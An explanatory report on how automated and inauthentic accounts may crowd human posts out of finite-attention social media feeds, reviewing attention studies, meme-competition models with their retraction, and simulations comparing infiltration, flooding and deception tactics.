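# Information overload, finite attention and the flooding of online platforms by automated accounts

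## What does it mean to flood a feed?

Flooding an online platform means posting in bulk to gain exposure. Social media users see only a small part of what others post, so a sender who adds a great many posts may push other people's posts out of sight without removing them. Software makes posting at that volume easy. Some researchers have modeled this danger, and others have looked for it in data from real platforms. Their answers can be hard to compare because "how many bots are there?" can mean several different things.

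Flooding fills a user's feed, the list of posts that a platform shows them. Most feeds start with posts from the accounts that the user has chosen to follow. Users can also reshare a post, passing it on to their own followers, and a post that enough people reshare can reach readers who have never heard of its author. Some feeds show the newest posts first. Others use a ranking algorithm that orders posts by predicting what the user will respond to, and in those feeds the volume of posts may matter less.

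An automated account, or bot, is one where software does all or most of the posting. Many bots are harmless and open about what they are, such as an account that posts train delays. An inauthentic account hides who controls it, and a person may well run it by hand. The two categories overlap when one operator uses software to run many accounts that pose as unrelated people. *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (2019), a modelling paper, examines this overlap by studying accounts that impersonate humans with malicious intent. It lists harms that earlier researchers had observed from such accounts, including financial fraud, the infiltration of vulnerable communities and the disruption of communication, and notes conflicting reports on whether disinformation campaigns have swayed elections.

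Bots can flood a feed without pretending to be people. A thousand posts from a labelled bot take up as much room as a thousand from a bot with a stolen photograph. A disguise may still help the operator win followers and avoid removal.

### Why attention runs short

That reason is older than the web. In 1971 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, published an essay called "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World". Its most famous line is that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2015).

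Simon argued that plenty of one thing means a shortage of whatever that thing uses up. Information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so as information grows, attention becomes scarce, and people need a way to divide it among more sources than they can take in. Deeshaa's *Herbert Simon — Information consumes attention* (2015) reproduces the passage. According to the blog Hapgood (2018), whose author returned to the essay decades later, Simon's key contribution was to shift the discussion of information overload from supply to attention.

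In a feed, finite attention means that a person can look at and judge only a limited number of posts. Information overload occurs when more posts than that arrive.

A friend who posts forty holiday photographs uses up attention too, without being hostile or automated. Bots matter here because they can keep up a volume that few people could, and because one operator can run many at once. The argument gives a reason to expect that extra posts will take some attention away from other posts, but no estimate of how much.

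### A feed with room for 15 posts

Suppose a reader looks at 15 posts each time she opens an app. Her feed is chronological, and 45 posts, all from people, have arrived since her last visit, so she sees a third of them.

Now suppose automated accounts add 45 posts, spread evenly among the human ones. The feed holds 90 posts and she still looks at 15. Each of the 15 is as likely to be automated as human, so the expected number of human posts she sees falls from 15 to 7.5. All 45 human posts are still there if she scrolls far enough, but her chance of seeing any given one has dropped from one in three to one in six.

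In general, if she looks at *k* posts, and her feed receives *H* human posts and *B* automated ones, the expected number of human posts she sees is

*k* × *H* / (*H* + *B*)

as long as at least *k* posts arrive in total. The 7.5 is an average. Chance alone would move the number around from one session to the next, and in roughly three sessions out of four she would see between six and nine human posts.

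The formula implies that each extra batch of automated posts displaces fewer human posts than the one before. The first 45 take 7.5 places from human posts, and another 45 would take only 2.5 more, because by then many of the new posts are displacing other automated posts. Most of the flood also never reaches this reader, who misses 37 or 38 of the first 45 automated posts.

The result leans on several assumptions, and changing them changes the answer a good deal:

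- **The feed is already full.** If only ten posts arrived between visits, five of them automated, she would see all ten, and the bots would have cost nobody any exposure.
- **The automated posts reach her.** They get into her feed only if she follows a bot, or follows someone who reshares one. Bots that nobody follows could post a million times without moving a single human post down her list.
- **The posts arrive evenly.** An operator who sends 15 posts in the minute before she opens the app fills every place, with a third of the volume. If the automated posts all went out overnight and the people all posted after breakfast, she sees no automated posts at all.
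- **She stops at 15.** If instead she scrolls until she has seen 15 human posts, she has to look at about 30 posts to do it. The human posts then keep their exposure and she pays for the flood in time.

The example also treats every post as taking the same amount of attention. A real reader may skip an obvious advertisement in half a second and spend two minutes on a friend's news, so the posts filling the 7.5 lost places could take rather less than half of her attention.

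### Traffic, accounts, posts and exposures

An exposure is one person seeing one post. A lot of public argument about bots goes wrong by confusing exposures with published posts. Four counts are in use, and they can differ greatly on the same platform on the same day.

A tiny hypothetical platform has 46 accounts, 45 run by people and one by a bot. Each person posts once and the bot posts 45 times. Ten of the people open their feeds, which carry all the human posts, and look at 15 posts each. Only one of the ten follows the bot. A search engine's crawler, a program that fetches pages to be indexed, requests 300 pages from the site, while the people request 100 between them. The bot posts through a programming interface and requests no pages.

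| What someone counts | One unit | Automated share |
|---|---|---|
| Web traffic | A request for a page | 300 of 400, or 75% |
| Accounts | A registered account | 1 of 46, or about 2% |
| Posts | A published post | 45 of 90, or 50% |
| Exposures | One person seeing one post | 7.5 of 150, or 5% |

All four percentages are correct, but only the last describes what people saw. It is usually the hardest to get, because the platform holds the records of what appeared on whose screen. The order of the percentages can also differ, since one bot with a huge following could have a tiny share of posts and a large share of exposures. The share of posts that AI wrote is a separate measure, because people can publish machine-written text from their own accounts.

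Headlines tend to report bots' share of web traffic. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites data from Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for millions of websites, showing that bots made 57.5% of webpage requests in June 2026. At the end of September, Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) still put automated traffic at more than half. Dead Internet Theory holds that non-human activity dominates the internet, and Osmonbekov's article presents the traffic data as having made this a measurable fact.

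That may be fair for page requests. It doesn't carry over to feeds, mainly because these bots fetch content rather than post it, so they take up no space in anyone's feed. Belson's *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* reports that search engine crawlers made up 40% of the traffic from bots whose identity Cloudflare had verified, and AI crawlers another 20%. Most of the AI crawling collected material for training models. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, Rynne Whitnah, an AI specialist at IBM, attributed a lot of the June figure to scrapers, indexing and direct requests to websites. Whitnah's colleague Sandi Besen added that a person who asks a research agent one question may set off about 20 searches.

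The percentage also depends heavily on which requests are counted. Cloudflare Radar's *Worldwide Overview* reports it as a share of requests for HTML pages, which excludes the images, scripts and video that go with them. Bots made 35.5% of requests of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which used Cloudflare's own data. A person's browser requests many files to display one page, while a crawler may request only the text, which probably explains much of the gap.

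Geography also distorts the number. In TechnologyChecker's June data, bots made 76.6% of requests in Singapore and 11.8% in Mexico. TechnologyChecker attributed the high shares to data centres, so the Singapore figure does not show that three-quarters of what people there read in their feeds is automated.

The date when bots supposedly overtook humans is also uncertain. Cloudflare's chief executive announced it in June 2026, but Osmonbekov reports that Thales, a French technology group that also sells protection against bots, dates it to 2023. In Belson's review, humans made only about 43% of page requests at the start of 2025 and 47% that December, so bots were already ahead by Cloudflare's own earlier count. The two Cloudflare series may classify requests differently, and classification does seem to affect these numbers. TechnologyChecker noticed that the bot share rose by about two points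 on a single day in September 2026, with jumps in the United States, Germany and Singapore, and suspected that Cloudflare had changed what it labels as automated.

### What would show that bots crowd people out

The case that bots make platforms vulnerable consists of three claims: that bots can take exposure away from other accounts, that this lowers the quality of what people see, and that it happens on real platforms at a scale that matters. People often argue for one of these claims with evidence for another.

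The 15-post feed supports only the claim about exposure, and only under its assumptions. A claim about quality also depends on what the automated posts were like and what they displaced. If seven flood warnings replace seven dull posts, the reader is better off. Arithmetic also can't establish what happens on real platforms, which has to be measured. What counts as "a size that matters" depends on the topic and the time. Bots might take 1% of all exposures on a platform, which most users would never notice, and still take most of what people see on one small topic in the week when that topic matters most.

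Crowding out is a fall in the exposure of some content because somebody added other content. Establishing that cause is difficult, and requires comparing what people saw with what they would have seen without the added posts. A count of automated posts, however large, isn't enough, since those posts may have reached nobody, or reached people who could see them without seeing less of anything else.

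Comparing a feed before and after bots arrive is not enough to measure their effect, because people may also start posting more. On a normal day, the same reader sees 15 of the 45 human posts in her feed, so each has a one-in-three chance of being seen. On election night, people post twice as much, and 45 automated posts arrive as well. She still sees only 15 posts, now out of 135, so each human post's chance falls to one in nine. Without the bots, it would still have fallen to 15 in 90, or about 17%. The bots therefore account for only a quarter of the fall from 33% to 11%.

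The most convincing evidence would come from an experiment in which a platform hid automated posts from a random half of its users, then compared how many human posts each half saw. Outsiders can't run that experiment, but they can sometimes study a sudden removal of bots. If a platform deletes a large batch of bots on one day, human posts on the topics those bots had flooded should gain exposure, and gain more than human posts on topics they hadn't. A third approach is to take a record of everything a set of feeds received, rebuild the feeds without the automated posts, and count the human posts that move up into view. This requires unusually good data and assumes that people would have posted and scrolled the same way without the bots, which is doubtful if the flood had already driven some of them to stop posting.

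## Does overload alone help weak content spread?

The 15-post feed was based on the assumption that a reader looks at a fixed number of posts, however many arrive. Data from real platforms support a weaker claim, that people respond to a smaller share of posts as more arrive, though their total response grows slightly. Whether overload favours bad posts over good ones is a separate question, which researchers have mostly studied with models that contain no bots, only ordinary users with too much to read.

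### Finite attention on real platforms

Hodas and Lerman (2012), in *How Visibility and Divided Attention Constrain Social Contagion*, followed web links as they passed through Twitter over three weeks in autumn 2010. They started with more than 3 million tweets and threw out links whose pattern of retweets looked like spam or a bot campaign, which left 2,072 links and about 487,000 people who had shared them. They then looked at users who had received a link exactly once, and asked how the chance of a retweet varied with *n*, the number of accounts the user followed. The curve that fitted best was

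0.22 × *n*^0.21 / (*n* + 0.53)

By this formula, someone who follows 10 accounts passes on a link about 3.4% of the time, and someone who follows 100 does so about 0.6% of the time. That is about a sixfold drop, smaller than the tenfold drop we would expect if attention were strictly fixed. Hodas and Lerman attribute the difference to people with more connections being more active on Twitter generally.

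Retweets peaked about two minutes after a link arrived in a user's feed and then fell quickly. The decline depended on how long the link had been in that user's feed, where newer posts were pushing it down. The age of the link itself made almost no difference, at least for its first ten days. *The Simple Rules of Social Contagion* (2013) concludes that well-connected people therefore slow the spread of a link, because each of them receives so many, even though they speed up the spread of a disease.

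Gomez-Rodriguez, Gummadi and Schölkopf (2014), in *Quantifying Information Overload in Social Media and its Impact on Social Contagions*, used fuller data, the public tweets of 5.7 million active users from July to September 2009. At the time, Twitter sorted every feed by time and made no personalised suggestions, so they could reconstruct which tweets each user had received, though not which ones the user had read. Up to about 30 incoming tweets an hour, the chance that a user retweeted a given tweet stayed roughly constant. Above that rate, the chance fell in proportion to λ^−0.65, where λ is the number of tweets arriving per hour.

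With that exponent, when the flow of tweets to an overloaded user doubles, each tweet's chance of a retweet falls by about 36%, but the user still retweets about 27% more in total. So extra posts take responses away from other posts, but less than one for one.

Only about 10% of active users were above the overload threshold. Half of all users received fewer than 50 tweets in a day, so for many people in 2009 the feed probably wasn't full, and a moderate number of extra posts would have displaced little. But the overloaded 10% made 45% of all retweets, so the posts they missed affected what other users saw. They had mostly overloaded themselves by following more people than they could keep up with. They also coped by being selective. Beyond about 100 followed accounts, the number of accounts that people retweeted from barely grew. A flood of posts from strangers might therefore affect such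 readers less than the number of posts suggests.

Both Twitter studies compare different people, and someone who follows 1,000 accounts may differ from someone who follows 10 in many other ways. In *The Ranking Effect*, an experiment that avoids this problem, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of the site's feed of popular posts and asked them to pick one to three posts they would like to read more about. Everyone saw the same sets of ten posts, but the order rotated from person to person. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut its odds of selection by about 40%. People didn't rate the lower posts as worse in quality and rarely mentioned position as a reason for their choice.

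The gap was larger in a working feed. *Paper Skygest* (Greenwood and Garg, 2026) describes a feed the two built for users of the social network Bluesky, which shows posts about academic papers, newest first. In their 2025 data, a user was four times as likely to like a post that appeared first as one that never got higher than fifth. They counted likes within 30 seconds of someone opening the feed, which favours posts at the top, but the same pattern held with longer windows.

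Whole platforms also show signs of competition. *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* reports that topics still peak at about the same height but rise and fall more steeply, and that attention moves between topics more often. *Competition Dynamics in the Meme Ecosystem* (2021) links growth in the number of memes to shorter lives for each, and suggests that the collective attention span is shrinking. Shorter lifetimes alone seem to me weak evidence for that, since more competition would shorten them even if each person's attention stayed the same.

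### Virality without quality

Lilian Weng and three colleagues published the first influential model of this competition in 2012. It concerns memes, which are pieces of information that people pass on, such as links, phrases or hashtags. Many posts can carry the same meme. The review *Coevolution spreading in complex networks* (2019) describes each simulated user as having a screen for memes received from others and a memory for memes they have posted, both with limited room. Weng's team varied how scarce attention was by changing how long users kept posts, according to *Whether tweets live or die depends more on network, competition for attention* (2012), a release from Indiana University.

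Gleeson, Ward and O'Sullivan (2013), in *Competition-induced criticality in a model of meme popularity*, cut the model down to a screen with room for one meme. It then runs as follows:

1. The program picks a user at random.
2. With a small probability μ, that user invents a new meme. Otherwise the user reshares whatever is on their screen.
3. The meme overwrites whatever was on the screens of the user's followers.

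All memes in this model are equally good, yet their popularity ends up very unequal. Kim, Park and Yook (2016), in *The origin of the criticality in meme popularity distribution on complex networks*, found that the probability of a meme getting *p* shares falls off as *p*^−3/2, provided that new memes keep arriving at a fairly low rate. Under that law, about one in ten of the memes that reach 100 shares goes on to reach 10,000. The most popular memes succeed by luck, because their early copies happened to be on the screens of people who reshared them before something else arrived.

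*Competition among memes in a world with limited attention*, a summary from Weng's own research centre, CNetS, states that finite attention and the shape of the network are enough to explain these differences, even if the ideas are equally valuable. The popularity of a post is therefore weak evidence that it is good. But the model can't show that overload *helps* bad posts. Its simulated users can't tell good memes from bad ones, so both have equal chances however much the users have to read.

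### Adding a preference for quality

Qiu, Oliveira and colleagues (2017), in *Limited individual attention and online virality of low-quality information*, gave the simulated users some taste. Each meme has a quality between 0 and 1, which might stand for truth, originality or beauty, and users prefer to reshare better ones. The simulations used a network of 1,000 users with 20 connections each on average. Every turn has four steps:

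1. The program picks a user at random.
2. With probability μ, the user posts a new meme, which gets a random quality between 0 and 1.
3. With probability 1 − μ, the user instead reshares one of the α posts in their feed. The chance of choosing a given post is its quality divided by the total quality of all the posts in the feed.
4. The chosen post goes to the top of the feed of everyone connected to that user. If a feed now holds more than α posts, it loses its oldest.

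Suppose a feed holds ten posts, one of quality 0.9 and nine of quality 0.1. The total quality is 1.8, so a user who reshares something picks the good post with probability 0.9/1.8, or 50%, and each weak post with probability of about 5.6%. The user can tell that the good post is nine times better than any of the others, but still reshares a weak one half the time because there are so many of them. If the nine weak posts all carry the same meme, that meme is as likely to spread from this feed as the good one.

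Calling the parameter μ the "information load" can mislead, because raising it increases the number of different memes in competition but not the number of posts. In each turn, a user sends one post, new or reshared, to each of their connections. If everybody posted twice as often with the same μ and α, the simulation would run through its turns twice as fast and reach the same outcome. The model therefore tests only one part of what a flood does, which is to present people with too many *different* things.

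### Discriminative power and diversity

Qiu and colleagues asked whether better memes become more popular across the network as a whole. Their measure, discriminative power, is the rank correlation τ (Kendall's tau) between quality and popularity, where popularity is the number of times users share a meme before it dies out. τ is the number of pairs of memes in which the better meme is also the more popular, minus the number in which it is the less popular, divided by the total number of pairs, with an adjustment for ties. If four memes rank A, B, C, D by quality and A, C, B, D by popularity, five of the six pairs agree and one disagrees, so τ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A τ of 1 means that the two rankings match perfectly, and a τ near 0 means that they are almost unrelated.

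A network where one excellent meme fills every feed would be a dull place, so they also measured diversity, using entropy:

*H* = −Σ *P*(*m*) log *P*(*m*)

Here *P*(*m*) is the fraction of posts across all feeds that carry meme *m*. With natural logarithms, ten memes that each account for a tenth of the posts give *H* ≈ 2.3. If one meme accounts for 91% and nine others for 1% each, *H* drops to 0.5. Qiu and colleagues divided *H* by its value at μ = 1 to compare feeds of different lengths.

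As μ rises and users post more new memes, diversity increases and discriminative power falls. At μ = 0 nobody posts anything new, and a single meme eventually takes over, usually but not always a good one. At μ = 1 nobody reshares anything, so diversity is at its maximum and quality makes no difference. When users look at many posts in their feeds, the network can stay very diverse with a fairly small loss of discriminative power.

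Notarmuzi and Castellano (2018), in *Analytical study of quality-biased competition dynamics for memes in social media*, worked out a simplified version of the model mathematically, and it gives a clearer sense of what overload does. Let *n*(*f*) be how common memes of quality *f* are in feeds, compared with how common they are among newly created memes. Let *q* be the average quality of the posts in feeds. Once the system settles down, arrivals and departures balance, and their equation reduces to

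*n*(*f*) = μ + (1 − μ) × (*f*/*q*) × *n*(*f*)

The μ on the right represents new memes, and the rest represents reshares, which favour memes that are better than the average in the feeds. Solving the equation for different loads gives these approximate values:

| Information load μ | Average quality in feeds | Feed space taken by the weakest third of memes | Expected reshares, quality 0.9 | Expected reshares, quality 0.1 |
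|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 4% | 9 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 19% | 2.5 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 27% | 0.7 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 33% | 0 | 0 |

Overload does not help a weak meme spread in this model. Its expected reshares fall by about half as μ rises from 0.1 to 0.75. A good meme loses far more, dropping from nine reshares to less than one. Weak memes end up with over a quarter of the space in feeds because people keep making them and good memes no longer spread widely enough to push them out.

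The length of the feed, α, no longer appears in this equation. Notarmuzi and Castellano's simulations also showed that α had practically no effect on the distribution of popularity, whereas Qiu and colleagues found that short feeds noticeably reduced discriminative power. These results may be compatible, since discriminative power is a rank correlation, which can change while the distribution of popularity stays the same. The equation must also fail for very short feeds, because a user who sees only one post has no choice to make. Still, the case that a high load weakens selection for quality seems stronger than the case that short attention does.

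Qiu and colleagues estimated both parameters from platform data. For μ, they calculated the fraction of original posts for each of a million Twitter users, which averaged about 0.75. For α, they used roughly 10 million scrolling sessions on the blogging app Tumblr in 2016 and counted how often a user scrolled and then paused for at least a second, which averaged about 14 times. When every simulated user had these average values, τ was roughly 70% of the model's maximum. When users varied as much as the real ones did, τ fell to about 0.17, which means that, ignoring ties, the better of two memes was more popular in only about 58% of pairs. Variation lowers τ because the small gain in discrimination from users who scroll a long way doesn't make up for the large loss from users who barely scroll.

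These estimates are rough because they combine posting habits on one platform with scrolling habits on another, and because a user who pauses on a post for one second may not have judged it.

### What the retraction changed

The 2017 paper became famous for a stronger claim, that under realistic conditions low-quality information was as likely to go viral as high-quality information. News outlets widely reported this as an explanation for fake news. The paper was retracted on 7 January 2019. Lee reports in *A Viral Study About Fake News Was Just Retracted* that one of the researchers had found errors in the calculations the previous spring, and that the team itself asked for the retraction.

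The paper had two errors. A software bug had produced one wrong value of τ, published as 0.15 instead of 0.17, which hardly matters. The other error was in the data behind the plot that compared how widely good and bad memes spread in the model. With the correct data, the model no longer reproduced the result that both spread equally widely, so the paper's best-known conclusion lost its support.

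τ probably stayed so low while that conclusion collapsed because it covers every meme, and under a heavy load most memes get few reshares or none, so chance determines much of the ranking. A meme needs a long chain of reshares to go viral, and users apply their preference for quality again at every link. In the simplified model, a meme of quality 0.9 has nine times the expected reshares of a meme of quality 0.1 at each link, so after five links its advantage is 9^5, or about 59,000 to one. Quality can therefore be a poor predictor of an ordinary meme's popularity and still matter a great deal for the few that spread widely.

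The editor's note on *Study retracted*, a PBS news story about the paper (Akpan, 2017), says that the paper's main results remain valid: the more overwhelmed people are, the more likely they are to share low-quality information, even when something better reaches their feed. It adds that limited attention alone is not enough to explain the viral spread of misinformation. Filippo Menczer, a co-author of the paper, told Lee much the same. A corrected manuscript by Qiu and colleagues still concludes that high-quality information has "little advantage". That is a fair description of τ but too strong a claim about virality.

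Qiu and colleagues also compared real articles on Facebook, using claims that Emergent, a rumour-tracking project, had checked in 2014 and 2015. The 383 articles that spread false claims or undermined true ones were as likely to go viral as the 742 accurate ones. Emergent's reporters chose the claims by hand from articles people were already sharing, so the sample may contain unusually many false claims that spread widely. But if inaccurate articles really are as likely to go viral as accurate ones, overload in this model does not explain why.

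Weak content may also spread because people often don't consider accuracy when they share. *Endogenous Attention and the Spread of False News (Extended Cut)* (2024) describes survey and field experiments by Pennycook and colleagues, who found a gap between how much Twitter users said they valued accuracy and what they shared. Prompts that drew users' attention to accuracy improved the quality of what they shared afterwards. If this explanation is right, an interesting false story can do well even in a nearly empty feed. That cannot happen in the model, because it uses the same number for a post's quality and people's inclination to reshare it.

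In Qiu and colleagues' model, everyone can also see a post's quality without effort. In practice, somebody has to spend time finding out whether a post is any good. *After One-Click Video* (2026) applies this to platforms that test new videos by showing them to a few users. If the number of test views is fixed and the number of new videos grows a hundredfold, the platform learns a hundredth as much about each one. With few enough test views per video, its judgement is close to a guess. Overload could do more damage this way than the model allows, but the paper's argument is about what a platform can learn, and it doesn't measure what then spreads.

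Notarmuzi and Castellano, who call the model "a gross oversimplification", list other mismatches with reality. In the model, a meme's popularity is closely tied to its lifetime, but Twitter data don't show this. Changing the shape of the network barely affects the model's results, yet on real networks some users have far more influence than others because of their position. And if users refuse memes they have already seen, the model stops producing the few enormous successes that made it look realistic.

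For the question of bots, the model's most important simplification is that all users are equally active and take a meme's quality into account when sharing it. Later versions therefore add accounts that post far more often than others or promote memes regardless of quality.

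## What do automated accounts do in the models?

Filippo Menczer and Alessandro Flammini of Indiana University, who helped build the retracted model, later added accounts that push worthless posts, and their group has revised the result several times since 2019. The versions share a basic design but differ in ways that change the numbers and sometimes the conclusion.

### The 2019 model

In *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas*, Xiaodan Lou, Flammini and Menczer kept the short feeds and the choice between posting something new (with probability μ) and resharing, but split the network into humans and bots. Each human follows each bot with probability γ, which they call infiltration.

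Each meme in this version has a quality, which is what it is worth, and a fitness, which is how good it looks to users. Users choose what to reshare by fitness alone. A human meme's fitness equals its quality. Bot memes all have zero quality, but they look as good as human memes at the lowest deception setting and better at higher settings.

Lou and colleagues ran the model on artificial networks of up to 10,000 accounts, with γ between 0.1% and 100%. Average quality dropped abruptly once humans followed about 1% of the bots, and diversity and discriminative power fell sharply at about the same point. Beyond that point, making bot memes more attractive made little difference because quality was already so low.

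That 1% is a share of the bots, so its effect on a user depends on how many bots there are and how many people the user follows. A later draft describes a similar way of growing networks, in which each new account follows three others. If the simulated humans in the 2019 model followed that few accounts and there were 500 bots, a user who followed 1% of the bots would have had five bots and about three people in their feed. A collapse at that point would be unsurprising, and we could infer little from it about platforms where people follow hundreds of accounts.

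### A network of real accounts

*Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics* (Truong, Lou and colleagues, 2024) introduced a successor called SimSoM. Its network comes from unusually political Twitter users, selected for sharing at least ten links to news sites in June 2017, including at least one to a site that fact-checkers rated as low in quality. To make the simulations faster, the team kept only a densely connected core of 10,006 accounts, then deleted links at random until the average account followed about 180 others, as in the original data.

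The original data excluded likely bots, so the team added about 500 inauthentic accounts, equal to 5% of the real ones. The added accounts follow only each other. The model's rules are the same whether software or a person runs these accounts.

With 500 inauthentic accounts, a typical user follows about 180 real accounts and five inauthentic ones when γ = 0.01. When γ = 0.1, the user follows 50 inauthentic accounts, and each of those accounts has about 1,000 real followers, more than five times as many as the average real account in the network. Reaching that many followers with all 500 accounts would be an extremely good result for an operator.

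Every feed holds the 15 most recent distinct posts from the accounts its owner follows. On each turn, a user is equally likely to post something new or reshare something from their feed. The simulation runs until the average quality of the posts in real users' feeds stops changing, and the team averaged ten runs for each setting.

SimSoM also separates a post's quality from its appeal, which is how likely people are to reshare it. For posts by real users, the program draws the two numbers independently. The quality numbers come from 110,224 tweets about COVID-19 from March 2020, all linking to news sites that the company NewsGuard had rated for reliability. Most of the links went to highly rated sites, so the average quality of a real user's post in the model is about 0.9. Retweets had only a weak and slightly negative correlation with the ratings (−0.13), so the team treated appeal and quality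 as unrelated. But NewsGuard rates whole sites, so its ratings don't distinguish good articles from bad ones on the same site.

The average appeal is about 0.17, and only about one real post in 30 has an appeal above 0.5. Inauthentic posts have a quality of zero, and each has a probability φ of getting the maximum appeal of 1. Otherwise, its appeal comes from the same distribution as for real posts.

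In this design, real users reshare without regard to quality, so the real posts that remain in feeds are on average as good as the real posts people create. Average quality can fall only when zero-quality posts take up space. The paper's "relative quality" is the average with inauthentic accounts divided by the average without them, so it roughly equals the share of feed space that real users' posts hold. A relative quality of 70% means that inauthentic posts occupy about 30% of what people see.

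### How a user picks a post

The chance that a user reshares post *m* from their feed is

*P*(*m*) = *a* × *e* × *r* / Σ(*a* × *e* × *r*)

where *a* is the post's appeal, *e* is the number of times the accounts the user follows have shared it, and *r* is its recency. The sum on the bottom runs over all the posts in the feed. Recency starts at 1 and declines with the time *t* that the post has spent in the feed, quickly at first and then more slowly:

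*r* = exp(−0.4 × *t*^0.4)

Here is a feed with three posts, the last of them from an inauthentic account:

| Post | Appeal *a* | Shares *e* | Time in feed | Recency *r* | *a* × *e* × *r* | Chance of a reshare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's new post | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 41% |
| An older post that three friends shared | 0.2 | 3 | 10 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 45% |
| An inauthentic post | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 14% |

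An operator can raise the inauthentic post's chance from 14% through deception or flooding. Deception raises it to 61% when the post has the maximum appeal of 1. The model represents flooding by having inauthentic accounts share the same post θ times, so that it looks more popular than it is. The post's chance is then 56% with θ = 8 and 91% with θ = 64.

The first eightfold increase in θ adds 42 percentage points and the second adds 35, which is nearly all that remained. Both tactics have a limit because a post can't get more than 100% of reshares.

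### Followers matter more than repetition

The published results, with the number of inauthentic accounts that a typical user follows in each case, are:

| Tactics | Inauthentic accounts followed | Relative quality |
|---|---|---|
| Infiltration (γ = 0.1) | 50 | below 50% |
| Flooding (θ = 64) | 5 | below 70% |
| Deception (φ = 1) | 5 | about 70% |
| Flooding and deception | 5 | below 70% |
| Infiltration and flooding | 50 | 40% |
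| Infiltration and deception | 50 | 40% |
| All three | 50 | 30% |

*Quantifying the Vulnerabilities of the Online Public Square to Adversarial Manipulation Tactics*, a draft from December 2023 (Truong, Lou and colleagues, 2023), gave the same percentages for θ = 32. The published version describes flooding a little differently and goes up to θ = 64, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but the matching percentages fit the idea that more repetition soon stops helping.

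Some arithmetic shows how 50 accounts can take so much of the feed from 180. Suppose that every account posts equally often and that inauthentic posts are as likely to win reshares as real ones. Let *b* be the share of arriving posts that come directly from inauthentic accounts, here 50/230, or 22%. The rest come from real accounts, which reshare with probability 1 − μ, and some of their reshares pass on inauthentic posts. The share of inauthentic posts in feeds, *x*, then satisfies

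*x* = *b* + (1 − *b*) × (1 − μ) × *x*

With μ = 0.5, real users' reshares raise the inauthentic share from 22% of the input to 36% of the feed (*x*). The simulation's loss is larger, at over half. A likely reason is that 180 is an average, and many users follow far fewer people. Someone who follows 30 real accounts and 50 inauthentic ones gets most of their posts directly from the inauthentic ones.

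At γ = 0.01 the same calculation gives only about 5%. Flooding and deception can increase that by getting inauthentic posts reshared more often, but half of what real users post is new and therefore authentic. Even if every reshare were of an inauthentic post, such posts would fill only about half of a typical user's feed. This helps explain why flooding and deception together do little more damage than either alone.

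Truong and colleagues conclude that infiltration is the most harmful tactic and that flooding has a smaller effect. The comparison depends heavily on their definition of flooding. A SimSoM feed contains distinct posts, so 64 shares of the same post fill only one of its 15 places. The copies make the post look popular but don't displace other posts. Flooding in this model is more like buying likes than like the flood in the 15-post example, where each automated post took its own place.

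An operator could also write distinct posts instead of repeating the same ones. If the five inauthentic accounts that a user follows each wrote ten distinct posts for every one from a real account, the user would receive 50 inauthentic posts for every 180 real ones. That is the same mixture as at γ = 0.1, where quality fell by more than half. Truong and colleagues point out that adding more inauthentic accounts has the same effect on quality as raising γ, and more distinct posts from the same accounts should have a similar effect. Flooding therefore does less harm than winning followers when the posts are repeated, but a flood of varied posts could be as harmful as the model's worst single tactic, provided that the accounts already have some followers.

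The comparison also leaves out the effort each tactic takes. To raise γ from 0.01 to 0.1, the operator has to persuade real users to make about 450,000 additional follows, whereas sharing a post 64 times takes a few lines of code.

### Why targeting influential users does less harm

Truong and colleagues found that average quality was significantly higher when an operator of inauthentic accounts targeted hubs, the accounts with the most followers, than when the operator recruited followers at random. To model targeting, they kept the total number of follows the same but made users with more followers more likely to follow inauthentic accounts. The result is surprising because a single reshare from a hub reaches thousands of people.

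Their explanation is that a hub, like every other user, has only 15 places in its feed. When inauthentic posts crowd into the hubs' feeds, they compete with each other for those places, and many disappear before anyone reshares them, so most other users avoid them. The hubs are worse off, but they have little effect on the average because there are few of them and every feed counts equally.

In this network, accounts with many followers also tend to follow many others (correlation 0.9), which matters too. Suppose the operator has 500 follows to distribute among ten users. One is a hub who follows 1,000 real accounts, and the other nine follow 50 each.

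- **At random**, each user follows 50 inauthentic accounts. These supply 5% of the posts reaching the hub and 50% of those reaching everyone else. The average across the ten feeds is about 45%.
- **By influence**, the hub follows about 345 inauthentic accounts and the others about 17 each. All ten then get about 26% of their posts from inauthentic accounts.

Targeting makes the hub's feed five times worse and the average feed much better. The example leaves out resharing, the reason for recruiting a hub, but random recruitment still did more damage than targeting in simulations that included it.

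For the same reason, networks with hubs are more vulnerable to an operator who recruits at random. Truong and colleagues compared the real network with versions in which they had rewired the links to destroy the hubs, the clusters of like-minded users, or both. Quality fell more in the networks with hubs. Real posts pile up in the hubs' crowded feeds and soon drop out, while inauthentic posts spread evenly across the quieter feeds and last longer there. Clusters made no significant difference when the operator recruited at random, but they reduced the harm when the operator recruited only liberals or only conservatives, because the posts stayed mostly within one political camp. Recruiting people who often shared misinformation also did less harm than recruiting at random.

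Truong and colleagues ran the targeting experiments at γ = 0.1 because the differences were significant only when infiltration was high, so these results apply to an operation that is already succeeding. In the 2019 model, targeting hubs was slightly more harmful than random recruitment when few humans followed bots, especially when users reshared a lot. Random recruitment became more harmful once infiltration exceeded about 1%. An operator with a small following might therefore do best by targeting a few influential users. Truong and colleagues say that attackers with limited resources need further study.

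The average over all feeds may also be the wrong measure of an operator's success. Someone who wants to discredit a candidate among undecided voters in one state, or to get a rumour in front of journalists, has no reason to care about everyone else's feeds. Targeting "backfires" only for an operator who wants to spread junk as widely as possible.

### Does overload make the harm worse?

Drafts of the Indiana model differ on whether bots exploit information overload, as arguments for worrying about bots often claim. The abstract of an intermediate draft of *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas*, from early 2023 at the latest, listed high information load and limited attention among the features that make online communities more vulnerable to manipulation. The December 2023 draft and the published paper state that the results are robust to changes in information load and feed length.

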